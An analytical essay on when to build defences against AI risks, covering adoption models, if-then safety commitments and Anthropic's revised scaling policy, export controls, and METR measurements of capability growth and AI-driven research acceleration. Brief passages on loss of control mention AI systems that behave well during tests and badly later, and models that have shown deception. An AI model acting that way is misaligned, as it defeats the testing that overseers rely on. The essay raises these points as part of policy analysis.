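Gans's model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and if AI is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner begins with a probability μ that AI is harmful. The more people adopt it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm, and full adoption reveals it for certain. If they can then abandon AI, the expected value of full adoption is:

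> (b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b

The first term is the expected result of the first period. The second is the benefit in the next period if AI proves harmless, and δ is the weight that the planner gives to the future. Full adoption is worthwhile when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, apparently by mistake, since his own expression for the expected value gives a plus.)

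Suppose that b is 1, d is 3 and δ is 0.9. If people couldn't learn, they should adopt AI only when the chance of harm is below 33%. If they can learn through use and reverse their decision, that threshold rises to about 49%. At a 35% chance of harm, they would expect to lose 0.05 in the first period and gain 0.585 in the second. The table uses these numbers in Gans's model to show what share of full adoption is best in the first period. For lab learning, it assumes that the laboratory has a 50% chance of finding a harm that exists.

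| Chance that AI is harmful | Learn through use, reversible | Learn through use, irreversible | Learn in the lab, reversible | Learn in the lab, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 59% | 100% | 0% |
| 35% | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Irreversibility slows adoption here too, as it does for Acemoglu and Lensman. Learning through use favours faster adoption, but at 40% it isn't enough to justify an irreversible step. The case for going faster is strongest where people can learn only by using AI and can stop using it. Gans's argument for acceleration therefore supports access that a developer can withdraw much better than it supports open release. In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommended running more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

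Neither model includes an attacker, who will adopt AI whatever the planner decides. Gans's model also assumes there will be a second period. Bostrom objects to trial and error because a society has to survive the harm before it can use what it has learned.

The models allow for a compromise. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors where the possible damage is small can adopt the technology freely and the most dangerous sectors have to wait. Gans suggests investing in cybersecurity and in tools against misinformation before anyone knows how serious the harm will be. In another paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, he finds that in many scenarios measures applied after a harm, especially legal liability, outperform restrictions imposed beforehand. Liability is less useful for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the damage.

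### Acting early with little evidence, or late with few options

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions that would be cheap to correct if they turned out to be wrong.

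The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly while the systems improve quickly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly about technologies becoming hard to change, and the report adds that rules can too. For example, companies that hold licences under a bad licensing law may want to keep it.

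Delay doesn't always produce much evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI, partly because incident databases rely on news reports. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if somebody is collecting it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest funding research on how people misuse AI and requiring reports of failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that policymakers set up reporting by leading developers to generate evidence. These systems take time to set up, so even a government that plans to respond as evidence arrives has to start some of the work early.

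In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock offer another way to soften the dilemma. They want governments to build the capacity to regulate now, but to keep their options open by not settling on detailed rules while information is poor. This approach fits Collingridge's advice well, because trained staff and good information are useful under many policies. It helps less with decisions that can't wait, because even a well-staffed regulator can't recall a model's parameters once a developer has published them.

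### Which harms people can learn from

People can learn from a harm by trial and error if it happens often enough to show a pattern, each instance is small enough to bear, and they can undo most of the damage. They also have to notice the harm, trace it to a cause, and put a defence in place before the next attack.

Ordinary fraud passes this test fairly easily. A company that loses money to a convincing fake email can change its payment rules the following week, and other companies can copy it. Most break-ins to computer networks also pass, but they become more dangerous when many organisations use the same software. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If criminals use one flaw against 10,000 hospitals on the same day, patients suffer far more than they would from ten break-ins, but defenders learn little more.

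Some harms are small and frequent but still hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that once schools rely on language models, it may be impossible to remove them even if they prove to harm learning. No single lesson does much damage, yet pupils may have left school before the results are clear. Trying AI in a few schools first would be a sensible way to find out whether it harms learning, and is similar to the experiments Gans recommends.

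Loss of control is harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly designed system to fail in a minor job long before anyone trusts it with an important one. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down and its designers would change it. This argument is persuasive for clumsy failures, which leave plenty of evidence, but less so for a system that behaves well during tests and badly later, because developers can learn very little from its good behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

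An engineered pandemic clearly fails the test, because the first one could kill millions of people and nobody could wait for a second to see the pattern. People can still gather evidence safely by looking for gaps in the controls on each step an attacker would need to complete, such as buying materials and using specialised equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan propose asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, and using the results to improve the controls. They also want better screening of synthetic biology orders, and they want this work to begin now, before any such attack.

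## The case for buying time: preset triggers, staged access and slower development

Better controls on synthetic DNA will probably not be ready by the time a model can help engineer a disease. If defenders can't finish sooner, and the first attack would be too harmful to wait for and learn from, governments and developers can still try to delay the danger. Some proposals would slow the spread of a capability while defenders prepare. Others would have developers commit in advance to withholding any model that passes a stated threshold, or would restrict and slow AI development more broadly. All of them would add to the policy delay in the timing condition.

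### The adaptation buffer

Toner wants only a modest delay, because a given capability quickly becomes cheaper to develop once one developer has shown that it is possible. Hardware improves, training methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

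Toner compares this to an imaginary nuclear technology that needs less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and the few advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear technology did not develop this way, so she thinks nuclear controls are a poor model for preventing AI misuse.

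Toner's alternative is to make the most of the adaptation buffer. This period starts when people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any model can do it. A government could use the time to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security and to plan for recovery from a major cyberattack. It could also prepare for biological threats by screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and funding antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Most of these measures do not depend on AI. Toner offers them as a sketch, since she is not a specialist in either field.

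She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is limited restriction, which adds to policy delay by pushing back the date when a capability becomes widely available. Developers already do some of this when they keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. The other is better forecasting of specific dangers, which adds to warning time. Uplift trials, for instance, measure how much a model helps people with the work of making a bioweapon. Unlike restriction, forecasting takes nothing away from legitimate users.

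Toner accepts that using a newer model than attackers have can keep defenders ahead to some extent in some cases, but somebody still has to build the model into a product and install it. Bernardi and colleagues make a similar point about adaptation in general, noting that pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and not only because people learned to be careful. For attacks on critical infrastructure, they suggest better intrusion detection, information-sharing networks, spare capacity and rapid repair plans, most of which a government has to organise.

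Toner acknowledges that the buffer may not always be long enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and international turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". The timing condition is too simple for that situation because it treats each defence separately. If one agency has to prepare for three threats, needs six months for each and can work on only one at a time, the last defence will not be ready for 18 months.

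### Thresholds set in advance

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure if an AI model is found to have a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes a version with three parts in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): a trigger, a test that shows whether a model has reached it, and protections that must then be in place. If the protections aren't ready, the developer delays the model.

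In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, above about 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The developer must then ensure that even a determined user reliably fails to get this advice, and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model's parameters. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to stop development as the model approached the threshold.

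The test is difficult to design. Ideally, researchers would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare their results with those of a group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment safely, but researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen, though such trials are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of the AI in a chat with novices, and use the transcripts to write quick automated tests.

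Most tests in 2024 were much simpler and asked models questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these probably can't guide a novice through months of laboratory work, but one that does well may or may not be able to. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a safety margin, which provides warning time by making the commitment take effect when a model seems close to the threshold.

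If-then commitments appeal partly because people can support them without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. People who expect it soon can also expect the protections soon, and those who think it will never arrive can expect to do little more than testing. This avoids the dispute over probabilities between Narayanan and Kapoor and those who want to build defences early. Karnofsky admits that choosing the right triggers still takes foresight, and he thinks such commitments suit a few large disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

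The promise to delay is the strongest part of the scheme. If a developer keeps it, its own model can't arrive before the protections are ready, however long they take. But the scheme can fail in two ways, and Anthropic ran into both. The test may not show whether a model has crossed the threshold, or the protections may take so long that the developer is unwilling to wait.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

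Anthropic published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

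The first important threshold worked fairly well. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on the protections that the policy required, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, says he believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse in these areas without a very similar policy, although he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

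In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that no longer promised to pause. Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous thresholds, slow government action and the need for protections that no company could provide alone. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If a test takes longer than the gap between models, its results will always be for an older model.

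The protections for later thresholds were even harder to provide. Karnofsky says people generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its models' parameters from state-backed thieves at those thresholds. According to a RAND report that Anthropic quotes, security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

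Karnofsky also says that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would force it into a very damaging pause, which he thought would bring little public benefit. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed the line and that protections were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But any company that runs a test and would be harmed by an unfavourable result has a reason to read ambiguous results in its own favour, and the pressure grows as the required measure becomes more burdensome.

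The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing protections, publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and sets public, nonbinding safety goals. Stronger security against state-backed theft has moved to the recommendations for the industry.

The difference is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets the threshold at models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. Once it is met, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use or steal the model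 to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and an externally reviewed risk report. These measures are useful, but Anthropic could carry out all of them and still be unable to make that argument.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already thought a real pause was unlikely, and the old policy had an escape clause. In 2023 this clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but a later version let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. They would rather the company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

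A public goal can push a company to build protections faster, and the record of the first threshold suggests that this matters, but it cannot delay a model until those protections are ready. Once Anthropic dropped the pledge, its policy no longer guaranteed that protections would come first at the higher thresholds, though the escape clause had always made that guarantee weaker than many people believed.

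*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should pause AI development. It suggests that people writing commitments in 2020 would have promised to pause if AI systems appeared deceptive or misaligned, and argues that models have now done, or nearly done, what those commitments would have described. It also argues that nobody knows which protections are appropriate. Anthropic also concluded that some protections were not ready, but decided that stopping alone would not help.

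### How much time one company can buy

If the leading company is four months ahead of its nearest rival and holds back a model for a year, the rival can release an equivalent after four months. The year-long pause then delays the capability by at most four months. If the danger is misuse, a long pause by one company therefore adds little time to prepare defences when competition is close.

Loss of control inside a laboratory is different, because a company that stops for a year avoids running its own dangerous model during that time, but rivals may create the same danger elsewhere. Anthropic argues in its July policy that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety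 restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument gives a company a reason to do what it would profit from anyway, but that doesn't make it wrong. The best reply is that a pause could change what others do. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signalled that the risks were serious and could have prompted wider action. Karnofsky expected most people to see it as a false alarm, because the company could not yet make a convincing case that its models were dangerous. He allows that a pause to raise the alarm may someday be the best option, but doesn't want the company to commit to one in advance.

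Even in 2024, Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, he treated them as trials for rules regulators could later impose on every developer. He imagined industry standards and outside audits beginning within one or two years, with regulation possible soon after. Regulation would remove the four-month limit in the example if it also covered the rival. Karnofsky now says that several laws require companies to have a safety framework, but none comes close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause.

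### Restricting who can get the capability

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose stricter controls to keep AI that could enable catastrophic attacks out of terrorists' hands, much as governments try to do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They argue that if one attack could kill millions, society can't wait to see how well it copes. Toner summarises their plan as tracking advanced chips, guarding models' parameters against theft and building technical safeguards into AI systems. She largely accepts their account of the danger but thinks indefinite restriction would fail and would require too much intrusion.

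*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models how such controls can weaken even if policy never changes. Each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worth having, and the gap grows between the number who want it and the number the authorities will tolerate. The controls fail when policing that gap takes more effort than the authorities can sustain. Sytsma does not regard failure as inevitable, because it requires three conditions to hold at once and policy can influence two of them.

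Measures that raise the cost of a capability, such as export controls on chips, buy a limited amount of time. Mosaic's claim to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the cost after two years gives a rough idea of how much. If the cost of a dangerous capability fell at the same rate, a control that multiplied the cost by k would delay each buyer by:

> delay in years = 2 × log₁₀ k

Doubling the cost of training a model would add about seven months of delay, and multiplying it by ten would add two years. These estimates assume that everyone has to pay to train a model, which is optimistic. If any developer publishes the parameters of an equivalent model, others can copy them for almost nothing and the remaining delay disappears.

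Enforcement costs also affect how long a regulator can restrict a capability. Suppose that ten actors would acquire the capability today if nobody stopped them, and that the number grows tenfold every two years. If watching each actor costs $1 million a year, a regulator with an annual budget of $100 million would reach its limit after two years. If its total costs only roughly tripled with each tenfold increase in actors, it could continue for about four years. These numbers are invented, but they show why Sytsma favours enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. Automatic checks by a few large cloud providers might qualify, while separate inspections of every customer would not.

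Sytsma recommends using the extra time to control the other inputs an attacker needs, since these may stay scarce after capable models have become common. This works best for biology. Karnofsky similarly wrote in 2024 that sufficient limits on materials and services such as DNA synthesis might make building a weapon infeasible even with expert advice. Software attacks have fewer inputs to control, because an attacker may need little more than a computer and a vulnerable target.

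Controls on AI models also become more invasive as the models need less computing power. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once a powerful model runs without a connection to a data centre, authorities can no longer detect misuse or verify how people use it. It concludes that safeguards modelled on nuclear ones are no longer enough. Toner sees the same problem but doesn't reject all chip controls. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. They are therefore better suited to influencing who trains frontier models than to keeping an older capability away from terrorists.

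Part of this dispute is about how long controls should last. When Toner presses people who say they support nonproliferation, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders have time to adapt, and she largely agrees. A temporary control also needs less surveillance, because it can end before there are too many people to watch.

### What defenders and other users lose

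A control that keeps a model from attackers can also keep it from defenders. If hospitals cannot use the best tool for finding flaws in their systems, the control may delay their defences by as much as it delays attackers, and so gain them no time.

Staged access, as in Project Glasswing, is the usual way to buy time, because chosen defenders can start work before most attackers get access. However, large technology companies are much easier to include in the first group than thousands of small hospitals and water utilities. Organisations left out benefit only when the first group's fixes reach them.

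Developers can also restrict particular topics and leave the rest of a model available. Anthropic's extra classifiers focus on chemical and biological weapons, and trusted users can get exemptions. Karnofsky describes how much work this takes. Engineers have to keep the filters fast and cheap, and staff must decide who deserves an exemption and deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked. He wants protections that reduce risk as much as possible for their cost to the business, partly because unreasonable ones can provoke a backlash against safety measures in general.

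A longer delay sacrifices more of a new model's benefits. If the model would have helped researchers find a treatment, some patients will never get it, even if everyone else gets it a year later. Acemoglu and Lensman's model suggests that society loses little from a short delay compared with the long-run gains from a technology, but the loss still falls on those patients. The case for delay is therefore strongest when it applies to a specific dangerous capability, has an end date or a clear condition for ending, and gives time to a defence that is already under way. Karnofsky's framework meets the first of these tests, since it doesn't restrict less capable models. He was cautious about applying it to open releases because he thought some dangers might justify tighter security for a private model but not the loss of an open one.

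### Slowing the frontier

Unlike limits on release, slower frontier development also gives people more time to prepare for misuse by whoever holds the newest model and for loss of control during training.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that governments move too slowly for the technology. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise tree, who takes a whole day to greet another tree. In September 2026 he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and seeking global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting outside evaluators. Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that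 commitment.

Outside evaluators could reduce the pressure that Karnofsky described, since people with less to lose from a pause would help judge whether a model was dangerous. They would not slow development by themselves, but coordination between companies would. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, requested such coordination seven months after the company dropped its own promise to pause. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic objected to stopping alone. But Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't see the race as a coordination problem, since some companies close behind the leaders would treat any slowdown as an opportunity. Amodei's plan depends on such companies joining in or on governments compelling them.

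Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can hold back a model without an industry agreement, but other companies might not do the same, and a rival could still release something similar.

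President Trump's opposition is a larger obstacle, because a government could compel companies that refuse to cooperate. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports his promise not to hold the technology back. Earlier that month he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Without government support, companies can still agree to slow down, but nobody can force them to keep the agreement or force others to join it.

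An agreement between rival states would also have to be enforceable. An analysis in War on the Rocks considers an arrangement in which each state monitors the other's specialised chips and must declare any training run above a certain size before starting it. The main benefit would be to warn both sides when a much more powerful model might be coming. The arrangement could suit both sides if they expected development to continue, if neither thought a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and if having to catch up in an emergency would do them more harm than giving up secrecy. But if a large lead could bring a permanent and decisive advantage, the leading state would have no incentive to accept monitoring, even though the state behind would welcome it.

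## How fast AI capabilities are rising

The value of a few months' lead and the harm from a few months' delay depend on how fast AI systems are improving. People often conflate three questions about this: how fast capabilities are rising now, whether the rise is speeding up, and whether AI systems that do AI research could keep it speeding up without extra people or chips. The evidence on the current rate is fairly good. The evidence of acceleration is newer and mostly secret, and what evidence exists on self-sustaining acceleration comes mainly from economic models with very uncertain inputs.

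### The length of task a model can finish

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A model's *time horizon* is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3, then one of the leading models, had a time horizon of around 110 minutes.

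METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks new results, explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to finish as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours, which makes b equal to 1. The curve then gives it a 99% chance of success on tasks of about ten minutes and a 10% chance on tasks of 144 hours. Both figures lie outside what METR can measure well, but they show why one horizon can't describe a model for every purpose. An attacker may be satisfied with one success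 in ten attempts, while a hospital can't rely on a security system that fails half the time.

The doubling time depends on which years and which tasks go into the estimate. In January 2026, METR (2026) published results on a larger set of tasks, with these trends:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
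| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Even on the new tasks, the confidence interval for that period runs from 107 to 161 days. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January values aren't final. A reasonable summary is that the doubling time has been about four months recently and seven months over the whole period.

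METR had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its new set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to half, which is hard to estimate when the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of 320 minutes was well below the longest the tasks could measure, the interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. After METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it marked all values above 16 hours as unreliable.

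A new set of tests followed on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Developers can train a model on millions of coding and mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check a choice of research direction that way, or at least not for months.

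### Other measures of the present rate

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026, with an interval from 159 to 166. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI also looked for a break in the trend in a separate analysis and found one in April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15.

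The technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*: each doubling of METR's 80% horizon has coincided with a rise of about five points on the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. Naam derived the rule by comparing the two measures, so it is unsurprising that this rate matches METR's trend.

On Epoch's index, frontier progress sped up in 2024 and then continued at a steady rate, with no obvious further acceleration up to the summer of 2026. However, an index like this ranks models better than it measures the distance between them. Ten points near the top may represent more or less added skill than ten points near the bottom, so a straight line on the chart could hide a real speed-up or slowdown.

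There is less evidence on how fast particular dangerous capabilities are rising. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete without help was doubling roughly every eight months. That estimate dates from December 2025, before Mythos Preview, and the pace has probably risen since.

### What a delay costs

If horizons double every T months, they grow by a factor of 2^(m/T) over a delay of m months:

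| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times | 6.3 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times | 256 times |

If a team studies today's models and spends a year building a defence, the leading models will have about three, eight or 16 times the horizon by the time it finishes, depending on the growth rate assumed. If the work takes two years, the horizons under the slow and fast assumptions differ by a factor of more than 20. A defence against attackers with the newest model therefore needs either a large safety margin or a method that works regardless of the attacker's skill, as air filters do.

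For a danger that begins at a fixed level of skill, the growth rate matters because it sets how soon the danger arrives. If the danger begins when models reach a horizon of X, and the horizon today is h, the time remaining is:

> time remaining = T × log₂(X/h)

A rise from 16 hours to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, needs 3.4 doublings. That would take around ten months at the 89-day rate, 13 or 14 months at the four-month rate and nearly two years at the seven-month rate. If a defence has a lead time of 18 months and the attacker has the frontier model from the first day, work that starts today would be in time only on the slowest of these trends.

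The formula is of limited use because nobody knows X for any real danger, and X may not even be a length of time. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It also found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

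METR's time horizons are good evidence of how fast AI is progressing in software, but a government shouldn't use them to decide when a disease or a cyberattack becomes possible, because a task's length doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Translating a large program into another programming language is a long task that can be harmless. Somebody trying to grow a pathogen, however, may be stuck on a problem that an expert could solve in five minutes, and a model that solves it has contributed more to the attack than one that writes software for a week. The same person also needs materials and practice with laboratory equipment, and time horizons measure neither.

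### Whether progress is speeding up

In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had given METR's staff unusual access to its internal data, and they worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they conducted about 15 interviews, and METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

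The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. If the 1.9 and 80% figures are right, AI adds about 0.7 years of progress at the old pace to each year of work.

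Both figures could easily be wrong. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also warned that its index covers work that is easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, METR said, which would make later progress look like acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

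Naam thinks much of the speed-up in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. This is compatible with METR's finding about training, because a company can hire more researchers and run more experiments while the computing power used for its final training runs grows at the usual rate.

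Three of the models that METR examined finished training between July and October 2026, and Anthropic had released none of them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay on the report, Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. He thinks this reading no longer holds once the internal models are included. Epoch's straight-line trend and METR's finding of acceleration may both be correct, since they describe different sets of models.

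Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says so at the start, and adds that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but governments still have little besides METR's word for a very important number.

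Anthropic had given a lower figure in August. Its public report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

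The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as one of its most serious thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer that commits to act at a specific level of research acceleration needs to be able to measure it, and nobody can yet do so to within 50%.

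### Progress on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks that staff give them. From March to October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says humans are still central to its research.

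Naam considers these figures far more informative than METR's. He estimates that agents at OpenAI are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and that agents at Google are that reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes. Extrapolating from the Epoch index to METR's scale gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, whereas an expert who knows the code can be as much as ten times faster. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend in the famous charts.

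OpenAI's published rates show how much this conclusion depends on the level of reliability. The table applies the success curve given earlier to the rates for March and October, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
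| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 19 months |

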